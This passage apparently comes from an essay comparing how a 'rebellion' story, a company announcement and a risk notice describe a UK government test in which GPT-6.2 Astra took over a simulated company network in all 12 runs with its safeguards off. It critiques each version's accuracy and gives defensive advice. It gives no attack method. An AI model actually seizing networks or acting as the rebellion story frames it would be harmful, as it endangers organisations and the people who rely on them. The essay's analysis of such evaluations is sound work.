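> In testing by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the institute's hardest cyber range in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. We rate its cybersecurity capability as Critical and are working with trusted defenders to protect the systems everyone relies on.

As a risk notice:

> Criminals or foreign states could use AI to take over an organisation's computer network. In a British government test in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, after researchers gave it only a goal. They had switched off its safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The test does not show how often this would work against a real company. The public version has safeguards, but models that anyone can download may have similar abilities in 2027. Organisations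 can reduce the risk by disconnecting what does not need to be online, installing security updates within hours and practising restoring their backups. People at home can turn on automatic updates and use passkeys where possible.

| | Rebellion | Company announcement | Risk notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The AI | The company and its model | Criminals or states using AI |
| Capability | Seizes a network in five hours | Solves the hardest range every time | Takes over one simulated network every time |
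| Conditions | Safeguards off | Run by an outside tester | Simulation, safeguards off, no defenders, head start |
| Uncertainty | None | None | Success against real companies unknown |
| Action | None | Trust the company | Separate steps for organisations and households |

Much of the rebellion story is true, including the five hours, the home-made tools and the experts' surprise. It misleads mainly by leaving out that the company was fictional and that researchers had told the model to attack it. It also makes the real safeguards sound like chains on a creature that was waiting to attack. The story adds suspense, which people would probably remember longest.

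Every figure in the company announcement is accurate, and it is the only version that gives the price, which matters because cheap attacks are easier to repeat. But it presents a danger as a product feature. It omits that the same ability could help a thief and that the test had no defenders. It also leaves "Critical" undefined, so readers could mistake the word for praise.

The risk notice gives readers the most useful information, but it also goes beyond what the test measured. AISI did not measure uplift, so the notice's first sentence is an inference from the test result and from real attacks. The advice for households is even less related to the test. It belongs in the notice because people at home will read it too, but it should not suggest that a passkey would have protected the simulated company.

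The notice is also nearly three times as long as the rebellion story and much less exciting, so few people would forward it to a friend. Naming one hospital and one patient might help, since stories with a single victim had a small advantage in Ward's experiment, but the notice would have to make clear that the case was hypothetical. For people who read only headlines, it could be shortened to "AI took over a mock company network with no security team in every UK test. Install your updates."
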